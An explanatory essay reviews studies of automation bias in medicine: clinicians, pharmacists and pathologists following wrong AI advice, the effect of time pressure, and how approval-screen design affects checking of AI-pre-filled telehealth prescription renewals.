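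The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so it can't separate two possible causes of the gap. ChatGPT's advice may have led some doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis, and other doctors may have needed good advice to get the case right. Lyell and colleagues could separate these effects because their students also worked with the alerts off.

This result is worrying for Glenn's reviewer because the doctors worked under favourable conditions. They had just been taught to distrust AI output, had an average of more than 12 minutes a case, and did not have to use the software. Training alone evidently did not protect them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt meant to make such doctors more careful. However, diagnosis is a different task from approving a renewal, and a fluent chatbot's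 wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than a wrong dose.

### Pharmacists comparing pills

Before a pharmacy dispenses a bottle, a pharmacist checks that the pills inside match the label. This work is quick and repetitive, so it resembles reviewing a queue of renewals more than diagnosis does. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025) reports a trial in which 30 US pharmacists did this check from photographs. Each checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without, in random order.

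The AI normally identified more than 98 per cent of pills correctly, but the researchers lowered this to 79 per cent so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. All the pharmacists saw whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence.

| What the AI advised | No AI: correct decisions | AI without confidence chart | AI with confidence chart |
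|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a wrong drug (good advice) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a correct drug (good advice) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a correct drug (bad advice) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong drug (bad advice) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The "No AI" column gives the pharmacists' unaided results for wrong and correct drugs, so each figure appears twice.

Overall, the pharmacists were slightly more accurate with AI. They were right 91.3 per cent of the time unaided, 94.2 per cent with the plain AI and 93.1 per cent with the AI and the chart. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when it was to reject a correct bottle. Pharmacists working alone accepted nearly 95 per cent of those bottles, but only 81 per cent when the plain AI advised rejecting them.

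The researchers also conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists from approving a wrong drug. This is the most dangerous mistake and the one most like approving a bad renewal, but the evidence for their conclusion is thin. Only two of the 100 AI cases involved this mistake, so the 15 pharmacists in each group made 30 such decisions in total. The group without the chart got 23 right and the group with it got 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

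The pharmacists took about five seconds to decide when the AI correctly approved a bottle. When it wrongly told them to reject one, they took 9.3 seconds without the confidence chart and 7.6 with it. They apparently noticed that the advice conflicted with the photographs and stopped to think, but some still followed it. The AI without the chart did not make pharmacists any faster than working alone. Those who had the chart were faster than those who had the AI without it for every kind of advice, so giving reviewers more information does not necessarily slow them down.

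### Changing an answer already given

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found, in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, that doctors who had already made a decision were quite willing to change it after consulting GPT-4. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, then answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4 or could question it directly, and could then revise their answer.

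The share of correct answers rose from 47 to 65 per cent among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black female patient. Most of the gain came from the first question, where only 12 per cent had initially chosen to send the patient to an emergency department. The researchers also looked for signs that AI worsened racial or sexual bias and found none.

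This is good evidence that doctors do not simply stick to their first answers, and in this case following the AI's advice would have helped the patient. But Goh and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong advice, so their trial cannot show whether the doctors were judging the advice or just following it. They also report that in May 2024 the same prompt sometimes led ChatGPT to recommend a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. Doctors who accepted the right answer because the AI gave it might well have accepted that recommendation too.

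An earlier experiment by Goddard and colleagues, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, did include wrong advice. General practitioners said which drug they would prescribe for a series of cases and then saw the software's recommendation. Some changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one, even though they had answered before seeing the advice. They were practising doctors making the kind of decision a telehealth prescriber makes, so the problem isn't confined to students.

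### Clinicians who did better than their advice

The best-known contrary result comes from a study of antibiotic decisions. Hospital patients with serious infections often start on an antibiotic through a drip, and switching them to tablets early is usually better for them and cheaper for the hospital. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, gave 12 such cases to 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. The clinicians had the usual information for every case, including a national decision aid, and a recommendation from an AI system for only some of them.

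Most decisions were much the same with or without the AI, and took about as long. The researchers concluded that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), from the research network behind the study, goes further and says the finding challenges concerns about over-reliance.

That is fair evidence against the view that doctors accept whatever a computer tells them, but weaker evidence that automation bias is absent. Each clinician answered each case only once, so the researchers never observed whether a clinician who had already formed an opinion kept it after reading wrong advice. They compared clinicians who had the AI for a case with those who did not, about 20 in each group. With groups that small, several clinicians could follow bad advice without producing a statistically detectable difference.

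The AI did influence the clinicians, but only towards keeping patients on the drip. Where the researchers found a statistical difference, the odds of switching to tablets were about an eighth as high with the AI's help as without it. The clearest shift came in a case where the AI recommended staying on the drip. The patient's real doctors had done the same, so following the advice was arguably right. In interviews, the clinicians described a cautious culture, and advice to leave treatment unchanged suited it. Half of them denied that the AI had changed their decisions.

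Renewing Glenn's lisinopril is also a decision to leave treatment unchanged. If clinicians accept that kind of advice more easily, they may scrutinize a recommendation to renew less than a recommendation to stop, even when stopping would be safer, though nobody has tested this for renewals.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger experiment with harder decisions. It studied sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors treat partly with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose complex cases in which their AI often gave poor advice, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment beforehand. The 228 participants, all US critical care physicians, typically took 106 seconds over a decision.

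Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the AI's recommendation, they would have chosen one of the best options only 31.8 per cent of the time. On this evidence, bad advice did not make specialists worse overall, and it may even have helped.

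The AI still influenced the same physicians. They chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8 per cent of the time, while physicians without AI arrived at that treatment only 8 per cent of the time, and its influence was not clearly weaker when the advice was poor. This did less harm because many used the recommendation as a starting point and adjusted the fluids or the vasopressors by one step, which often gave a better plan. One physician wrote that the AI made them spend longer thinking about the patient, because it felt as if someone were judging the decision.

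Sepsis treatment allows that kind of partial disagreement. The physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from, and a slightly wrong recommendation was usually close to a good one. Glenn's clinician can make a similar correction by changing 20 mg to 10 mg. But if his kidneys are failing, a small change may not make the renewal safe, and the clinician would then have to reject it.

### Why the results differ

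These experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for the results. Some explanations fit better than others.

#### Expertise

The clinicians who coped best were largely specialists in the relevant field. A third of the antibiotic group specialised in infectious diseases, and the sepsis physicians worked in critical care. The students did worst. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a cleaner comparison, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The accuracy of very experienced readers also fell sharply, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but this drop was more than a third smaller.

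*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found inconsistent results on whether experienced clinicians gain less from AI than others. Familiarity with the particular problem probably matters more than general experience. A family doctor may know lisinopril well enough to notice a bad renewal at once, but Doctronic's list also includes eye drugs, antidepressants and blood thinners, and few doctors know all of those equally well.

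#### Whether the clinician decided first

Clinicians who decide before seeing the software's advice have their own answer to compare it with, and a pre-filled prescription removes that step. Deciding first is a plausible safeguard, but these trials do not establish that it works. The physicians in the chest-pain trial and Goddard's general practitioners all answered before seeing the advice, and many still changed their minds. The sepsis physicians saw the advice first and did fairly well. None of these experiments included a proper test, which would give the same wrong advice to one group before it answered and to another group after.

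#### How easily the clinician can check

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. The pharmacists could settle most cases by comparing two photographs, and they were correct in about four out of five cases even when the advice was wrong. The students had to open a reference, read it and connect it to the patient's history, and most of them failed when the software was wrong.

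By that standard, the clinician can easily check the dose in Glenn's renewal, since comparing the transcript with the prescription takes a few seconds. Checking kidney function is harder because there may be no test result on the screen.

The software's explanations do not necessarily make its recommendations easier to check. Clinicians in the antibiotic experiment opened the AI's explanations only 9 per cent of the time. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. These findings are a problem for the FDA's approach, which exempts some software from device rules partly because professionals can review the basis for its advice. A developer can meet that criterion by providing an explanation, even if clinicians rarely read it.

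#### How often the software is right

People check a reliable system less, and earlier research cited by Lyell and colleagues found that highly accurate automation worsens automation bias. Most of these experiments used unreliable software, because researchers need many errors to study. When the students had decision support, it was wrong in half of the cases, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into three of their six cases. In Utah's first five months, by contrast, only about 3 per cent of the renewals that the software recommended were rejected by both reviewing physicians. A reviewer there could approve dozens in a row before reaching one that a colleague would also reject.

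Better software can make patients safer even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose one system gives bad advice in 10 of every 100 renewals and its wary reviewers miss half of those, so five bad prescriptions go out. A second system gives bad advice in one of every 100 renewals and its complacent reviewers miss 80 per cent of the mistakes, so fewer than one bad prescription goes out per 100 renewals. The second service is much safer, but its reviewers catch only one bad prescription in every 500 renewals, and the company will reasonably question whether the reviews are worth paying for.

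That arithmetic depends on knowing where the mistakes are. Sivaraman and colleagues also tested their AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. Renewal software could likewise perform excellently on average but make most of its errors with patients who have kidney disease and take six other drugs. A reviewer who had learned to trust the software from hundreds of simple cases would trust it with these patients too.

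Imperial College London's *New tools to tackle antimicrobial resistance* describes an AI tool that achieved 100 per cent accuracy in a simulated prescribing test in 2026. That is a strong argument for using the tool, but a trial in which the software makes no mistakes cannot show whether clinicians would notice one.

### What simulated cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of invented patients, because they let researchers be sure of the right answer. However, the participants know that nobody will be hurt. A reviewer who has a real patient and could lose their licence may be more careful than Lyell's participants, who were students and received two cinema tickets for taking part.

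There are at least as many reasons to expect real reviewers to do worse. The participants volunteered, knew that researchers were recording their answers, and in several trials had just been told that the software could be wrong. Most reviewed no more than 12 cases, though the radiologists read 50 mammograms and the pharmacists checked 200 bottles in about an hour. No one has studied a reviewer on the thousandth renewal of the month, after weeks of correct recommendations and with another 80 cases waiting. None of these experiments paid participants by the case or compared their speed with a colleague's.

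Bad cases were also far more common than in practice. Nearly a quarter of the bottles in the pharmacist trial contained the wrong drug, while the researchers put the real rate of dispensing errors at 1.5 per cent. A person who finds a mistake every few minutes has a reason to keep looking. The cases also gave careful participants the information they needed to get them right, which Glenn's reviewer may not have.

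Trials in working clinics avoid some of these problems. In Kenya, researchers tested a generative AI tool with more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved the quality of decisions, with no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. This is better evidence than any vignette that AI can help clinicians with real patients. But the trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice, and a clinician who accepted every recommendation from a good tool would also have improved. The clinicians were also treating patients in person, whereas a telehealth reviewer usually knows the patient only through the software's account and has little else to check it against.

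## What time pressure does to checking

Most participants in those experiments had plenty of time for each case. A telehealth clinician with a full queue may not, and quotas or per-case payment can lead clinicians to work even faster.

### Seventy-two seconds a request

If a clinician has to clear 400 renewals, including Glenn's, in an eight-hour shift without breaks, each gets an average of 72 seconds. A laboratory worker examining slides at the federal limit averages 4.8 minutes a slide, four times as long.

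If Glenn's interview is 600 words long and the clinician reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes 150 seconds. Reading 400 interviews of that length would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, not counting time to check doses. In 72 seconds, the clinician could read 288 words if they did nothing else. If opening the case, looking at the pharmacy record and signing take 20 of those seconds, the clinician has time to read only 208 words, about a third of the interview.

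A hurried clinician is most likely to skip the transcript, because the software's note covers the same material in fewer words. But if the software has missed Glenn's new dose, only the transcript shows it. Checks that can't be done on the screen are even harder to fit in. A five-minute phone call to ask about his kidneys uses up the time for four other patients.

A clinician can still judge a familiar renewal soundly in much less than 150 seconds. Someone who has renewed lisinopril thousands of times knows what would make it unsafe and can check directly for swelling, a cough, a new drug or a potassium result. Sivaraman and colleagues tested critical care physicians on harder cases, and the physicians made a quarter of their decisions in 73 seconds or less, though those quick decisions weren't necessarily good.

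A clinician who averages 72 seconds per request can also spend longer on some than on others. If 360 of the 400 requests take 45 seconds each, the other 40 can have more than five minutes each. A sensible clinician would work this way, but it requires recognising each of the 40 difficult requests within 45 seconds. The software's warnings help with that, except in the cases it has wrongly classed as routine.

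### Pathologists with a countdown

Few researchers have tested how experts use AI advice under a deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, which helps laboratories decide whether a sample is suitable for a genetic test. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

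The AI was a real system that did well on about half of the images and badly on many of the rest. The researchers defined automation bias strictly, counting a case only if the expert's first estimate, made without the AI, was on the correct side of a 25 per cent cut-off, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 per cent. The count was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each.

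Time pressure did seem to make the mistakes bigger. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the AI across all the images. The researchers scored this reliance from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), so an expert who first said 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a small but statistically significant change.

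For prescribing, the number of reversals matters more than their size, because Glenn's clinician either renews the lisinopril or doesn't. The unchanged number is therefore mildly reassuring, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a moderate increase. The 7 per cent figure understates how often experts gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong, because its denominator includes images on which the AI was right. But some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without AI.

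The group had reported the main results earlier, in Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, where they acknowledge that pathologists' real deadlines come from the volume of specimens, not from a time limit on each one. A clinician with 400 renewals can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones, which the countdown did not allow.

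Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied a different bias, apparently in the same 28 experts. The experts followed the AI more closely when it agreed with a mistake they had already made. Time pressure weakened this tendency, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

### Deadlines for people who are not clinicians

The clearest evidence that a deadline makes people accept bad advice comes from a game in which US adults, recruited online, prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). The screen showed all the information they needed, which was the symptoms and a set of treatment rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent.

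In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without timers or with timers that included a recommended 60 seconds per patient. The table shows the results without and with timers. Participants scored 100 for choosing the best medicine and 50 for choosing the inferior one.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Seconds per patient | Poor advice followed | Average score |
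|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86, then 44 with timers | Not applicable | 66, then 51 |
| Before the participant answered | 76, then 41 | 41%, then 59% | 77, then 74 |
| After the participant answered | 79, then 55 | 36%, then 44% | 79, then 76 |

A pre-filled prescription most resembles the middle row, where the timers significantly increased the share of poor advice that people followed. However, "poor advice" includes the inferior medicines, which still treated the patient. The timers also lowered scores far more among people who had no AI. A telehealth company could fairly cite this as evidence that a hurried person does better with decent software than without it.

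In the other experiment, 159 people worked with timers that switched on and off every five minutes. When the advice came first, participants followed poor advice 51 per cent of the time without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues think the design hid the effect of time pressure, because people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers were off. If clinicians do the same, they may continue to check less carefully after a busy period ends.

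In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 members of the public. Participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and decided again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second view and in 14.8 per cent after a 10-second view. The system improved their accuracy most after the 2-second view.

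When the system was wrong, it led many participants to abandon a correct answer. Accuracy on those trials fell by 44 per cent after a 2-second view of the faces and by 31 per cent after a 10-second view. The researchers had predicted a larger fall after the shorter view, but the difference was not significant. The test was weak because each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time. The time limit also applied only to looking at the faces, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer.

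Older experiments found mixed effects of time pressure on reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to reconsider an answer usually relied on the AI less. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because hurried people may simply do whatever is quickest. Someone who has already answered saves time by keeping that answer, while someone who starts with the AI's answer, such as a clinician reviewing a pre-filled prescription, saves time by accepting it.

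### Recent studies of clinicians

Most studies of clinicians under time limits do not test how well they check software's advice. *The PERFORM Study* tested trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology on written scenarios. Their accuracy fell from 73.2 per cent without a time limit to 49.6 per cent with one, or to 56.5 per cent after adjusting for harder questions. Language models' accuracy fell from 76.9 to 67.5 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The doctors and the models worked separately, so nobody was checking the software's advice.

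*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) also compared doctors with language models, on which preventive services to offer in a short visit. Under time pressure, the doctors concentrated on the services with the greatest benefit but became less consistent. That focus is reasonable when time is short, and Glenn's clinician would need to do the same. The inconsistency is more troubling because two patients with the same kidney problem could get different answers.

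*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a research review, lists time pressure among the factors that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions. This is sensible, but the deadline experiments only partly support it, and none of them tested clinicians checking a prescription.

### Short visits

Evidence on real prescribing comes from much larger studies, nearly all without AI. The largest, *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023), covers 8.1 million US primary care visits with 8,091 physicians in 2017. It measured visit length from time stamps in the electronic record and compared each physician's shorter visits with their longer ones, which removes the effect of some doctors being both slower and more careful.

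| Type of prescribing | How common it was | Change with each extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics that were inappropriate for a respiratory infection | 55.7% of 222,667 visits | Down 0.11 percentage points |
| An opioid together with a benzodiazepine, for pain | 3.4% of 1.57 million visits | Down 0.01 points |
| Drugs that people aged 65 or over should usually avoid | 1.1% of 2.76 million visits | Up 0.004 points |

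These effects are small. An extra ten minutes, more than half the length of a typical visit, would be associated with a fall in inappropriate antibiotic prescribing from 55.7 to about 54.6 per cent. It is also uncertain whether shorter visits lead to more of this prescribing, since writing an antibiotic prescription may end a visit early.

The drugs that older people should avoid are the nearest match to Glenn's renewal, because many of those prescriptions were probably refills. Longer visits did not reduce prescribing of these drugs. Neprash and colleagues suggest that refilling a drug may take less time than discussing whether to stop it, and that a doctor with extra minutes may spend them on something else. A doctor interviewed for *A qualitative study on the challenges in deprescribing for elderly patients*, who had 30 patients to see in a morning, similarly reported having no "time or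 energy to simplify the prescriptions".

The study offers little evidence about a 72-second approval because the researchers left out visits shorter than five minutes, partly to exclude those that were only for a refill. A minute had a small effect in an 18-minute visit, but it could matter more when the clinician has only one.

### Late in the day and behind schedule

In *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, Neprash and Barnett (2019) examined 678,319 appointments with 5,603 US primary care physicians. All the patients had a new pain complaint and no recorded opioid prescription in the previous year. The researchers again compared each physician's appointments with one another.

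| Decision | First 3 appointments | 19th to 21st | Under 10 minutes late | An hour or more late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller | 14.3% | 14.6% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| Referral to physiotherapy | 6.8% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Only opioid prescriptions became more common later in the day. If doctors had prescribed opioids all day at the rate of their first three appointments, they would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions in this sample. First prescriptions for high blood pressure and high cholesterol did not increase. Time pressure may therefore mainly increase prescribing of drugs that patients expect and that doctors need time to refuse.

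Neprash and Barnett cite a single-centre study with a similar pattern for antibiotics, in which prescribing rose from about 40 to 48 per cent over the day in cases where antibiotics were only sometimes or never appropriate. They also cite single-centre studies in which flu vaccinations fell from 44 to 32 per cent and mammogram orders from 63.7 to 47.8 per cent. Both are useful extra work, as is ordering a potassium test before renewing lisinopril.

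*The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* (Matulis, Swanson and McCoy, 2024) found no evidence that short appointments increased opioid prescribing at five Mayo Clinic practices in Minnesota. The study covered 45,471 visits, of which 1,233 were booked for 15 minutes and the rest for at least 30. Among patients with acute pain and no recent opioid use, the odds of getting an opioid were 45 per cent lower in the short appointments. The odds did not differ significantly for patients with chronic pain or recent opioid use.

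### Haste, fatigue, case mix and demand

A doctor running an hour late is short of time, but may also be tired, and may be late because the patients that day are unusually ill. Neprash and Barnett's results for lateness are better evidence of haste than their results for the order of appointments, because the lateness analysis compared appointments that began at the same hour. The researchers still could not observe how much pain the patients were in or what the doctors were thinking.

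The best test of decision fatigue found no evidence of it. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line, who decide how urgently each caller needs care. When the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, tired and fresh nurses took calls at the same time, and the system assigned callers to them more or less at random. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. They published their predictions in advance, so they could not search the data for a pattern afterwards.

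Tired nurses were no more likely to fall back on their usual rating or to choose a more urgent one. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This makes fatigue a less convincing explanation for bad decisions late in the day, at least in repetitive remote work like a telehealth reviewer's. But Andersson and colleagues did not test what happens when nurses have to handle calls faster.

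Differences between patients probably explain much of the Mayo Clinic result. Schedulers there gave short appointments to patients with simpler problems and longer ones to patients with complex conditions, who were more likely to need strong painkillers. Matulis and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure but think others remained. They also suggest that doctors with 15 minutes may have avoided opioids because they had no time to discuss the risks. If so, time pressure can reduce prescribing when prescribing takes longer than not prescribing.

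Differences between doctors also make the effect of time pressure hard to isolate. Among 440 Norwegian general practitioners, the busiest fifth prescribed antibiotics for 36.6 per cent of respiratory infections and the least busy fifth for 28.1 per cent, according to *What out-of-hours antibiotic prescribing practices are contributing to antibiotic resistance*. Haste could explain the gap, but a doctor who sees twice as many patients may also have a different practice, patients and habits.

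Patient demand and time pressure are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. In *Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics?*, a review of European research, time and work pressure was the organisational factor that studies mentioned most often. Doctors said that prescribing an antibiotic was quicker and easier than explaining why the patient didn't need one. Patient demand creates the need for that explanation, which a doctor with more time could give.

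In telemedicine, there is better evidence that patients want prescriptions than that clinicians rush. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* reports that adults with respiratory infections at one such practice were more likely to give the clinician five stars if they got a prescription, whether or not it was an antibiotic. Patients also rated longer visits higher, so a clinician who wants good ratings has reason both to prescribe and to slow down.

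*Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared 27,686 children's virtual visits for respiratory infections. Children who used a commercial service were more likely to get antibiotics than those who saw a primary care clinician online. The commercial services were also more likely to record a diagnosis that justified an antibiotic, so clinicians in both settings followed the rules for the stated diagnosis about equally often. An auditor who checked only whether the drug matched the diagnosis would have missed the difference in prescribing. Shorter visits might explain that difference, but so might sicker children, more insistent parents or the lack of an existing relationship.

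### Whether haste and software make each other worse

There is reasonable evidence that haste worsens some prescribing, though usually only slightly, and good evidence that wrong advice from software leads people to miss errors they would otherwise catch. Nobody has demonstrated that these effects combine when a hurried clinician approves a pre-filled prescription in telehealth.

Suppose clinicians with enough time and no software would miss 20 of every 100 unsafe renewals. Haste alone would raise this to 30, and wrong software advice alone would raise it to 40. Hurried clinicians who get wrong advice would miss 50 if the two effects add up, and more if each effect strengthens the other.

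The experiments don't settle which is right. In the pathology study, the countdown increased the average error by 1.7 points when experts worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference between those effects was not statistically significant. The alien game had a similar pattern. On average, software may partly protect people from the effects of haste, because most of its advice is useful.

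A reviewer's job is to catch wrong advice, but there is less evidence on how time pressure affects this. The deadline clearly increased acceptance of poor advice in one of the two alien experiments, but not in the other experiment or in the pathology and face-matching studies. Even the positive result does not prove that time pressure worsened overreliance on the AI. Hurried participants without AI also made many more mistakes, so some of those who chose the AI's wrong medicine under pressure might have chosen it anyway. Rosbach and colleagues and the other teams included few AI errors in their studies, so their null results are weak evidence that the effect is absent.

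The studies of ordinary prescribing don't fully apply either. A hurried doctor may prescribe an antibiotic to avoid a long conversation with a disappointed patient, but an asynchronous reviewer doesn't see the patient. Refusing still takes longer than approving, because the reviewer has to write to Glenn, order a test or pass the case on, so I expect hurried reviewers to lean towards approval in telehealth too.

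A randomised trial in a working telehealth service could settle the question. Clinicians would review their usual queue of renewals, some with the software's recommendation filled in and some with only the patient's answers and records. They would have an average of 72 seconds a case on some days and three minutes on others, with the pace set by the size of the queue instead of a countdown. The researchers would add test cases with known errors and stop any that a clinician approved from reaching a pharmacy. Some errors should be visible on the screen, and others should be detectable only with a blood test missing from the record. The researchers would also have to count the safe renewals that clinicians refused, because a clinician could catch every error by rejecting everything.

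To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a compounding effect of 10 percentage points, the trial would need roughly 750 seeded cases in each of the four conditions, or 3,000 in all, and more if clinicians differ greatly from one another. If seeded cases made up 2 per cent of the queue, so that errors stayed rare, the clinicians would review 150,000 requests. With half of the requests reviewed at each pace, that is about 650 eight-hour shifts, or a month's work for about 33 clinicians. A large telehealth company could run this trial, and it would already have the queue, the software and the time records.

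## How the approval screen weakens or strengthens checking

Glenn's clinician may have only 72 seconds for his renewal, and the screen influences how they spend them. Its designers choose which fields the software fills in, which warnings appear, and how much work it takes to refuse. A service can use these choices to improve checking as well as to speed it up. Researchers have tested some of these features on working prescribers, mostly without AI, but they seem never to have tested others, such as approving prescriptions in batches.

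### Pre-filled drugs and quantities

A default is what happens if the clinician changes nothing. Keeping it takes no effort, and the clinician may also read it as a hint about what is normal.

In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments* (2020), Montoy, Coralic and colleagues varied the default number of opioid tablets on the prescribing screen at two California emergency departments. In some weeks the box showed 5, 10 or 15 tablets, and in others it was empty. The 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions, and for each tablet added to the default they prescribed about 0.19 more per prescription. Raising the default from 5 to 15 would therefore add about two tablets. The clinicians mostly used their own judgement, but a default unrelated to the patient still influenced them.

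Defaults can be much stronger when the prescriber has no firm opinion. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) describes a Pennsylvania health system that changed its screen so that patients would get the generic version of a drug unless the prescriber ticked a box. Generic prescribing rose from 75.3 to 98.4 per cent. This default helped patients, since generics cost less and usually work just as well.

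In Glenn's renewal, the clinician probably has a firmer opinion about the drug than about whether to prescribe 30 tablets or 90. The quantity is easy to overlook, but it determines when anyone will next check on him. A default of 90 tablets instead of 30 delays that check by two months, even if he has no recent potassium result. A cautious service could pre-fill 30 tablets whenever the result is missing.

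Neither study tested a prescription that software had filled in completely. In such a prescription, the default covers the decision to prescribe as well as the details, so its effect could be larger.

Offering several options can make physicians less likely to keep a patient's existing treatment. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which some primary care physicians saw two, three or four suitable alternatives to a patient's current plan. They were more likely than the other physicians to change the plan. In a scenario about an opioid refill, they were nearly twice as likely to switch away from the opioid when the screen listed several anti-inflammatory painkillers. The experiment involved 402 physicians and found no sign that extra choices made them more likely to keep the current plan.

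The approval screen for Glenn's renewal could use this idea by replacing the single "approve" button with three choices: renew for 90 days, renew for 30 days and order a blood test, or ask Glenn a question. However, the alternatives in the experiment were all appropriate, and a longer list helps only if someone has checked the options on it. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a test in which 101 radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when a language model gave them a list of possible diagnoses.

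### Too many alerts

An alert interrupts a clinician who would otherwise carry on. But if most alerts are irrelevant, clinicians get used to dismissing them and may dismiss an important one too.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about two million outpatient drug orders, which triggered 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 53 per cent of the alerts. Reviewers who checked a sample against patients' charts judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but that share varied greatly by type of alert.

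| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | About 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | About 69 |

Prescribers dismissed allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, although they were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A telehealth company that tracked only the override rate would miss this difference. Many recorded allergies are mild or mistaken, so prescribers have good reason to ignore those alerts. A kidney alert requires them to look up a result and perhaps recalculate a dose, which takes longer than clicking past it.

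Spending ten seconds on one alert would take about a seventh of the time available for Glenn's renewal. Showing fewer alerts would save time, but the Australian medical students did worst when the alert they needed was missing. A service should therefore check overrides against patients' charts and remove only the alerts that prescribers were right to ignore.

The company that writes the alerts may also have other interests. For example, the medical-records company Practice Fusion took money from an opioid maker to add an alert.

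### Drafts ready to send

Many US clinics let patients send questions through an online portal. Software can now draft the reply, and the clinician sends the draft, edits it or writes a new one. These drafts are probably the closest everyday equivalent of a pre-filled prescription, and clinicians are fairly selective about using them.

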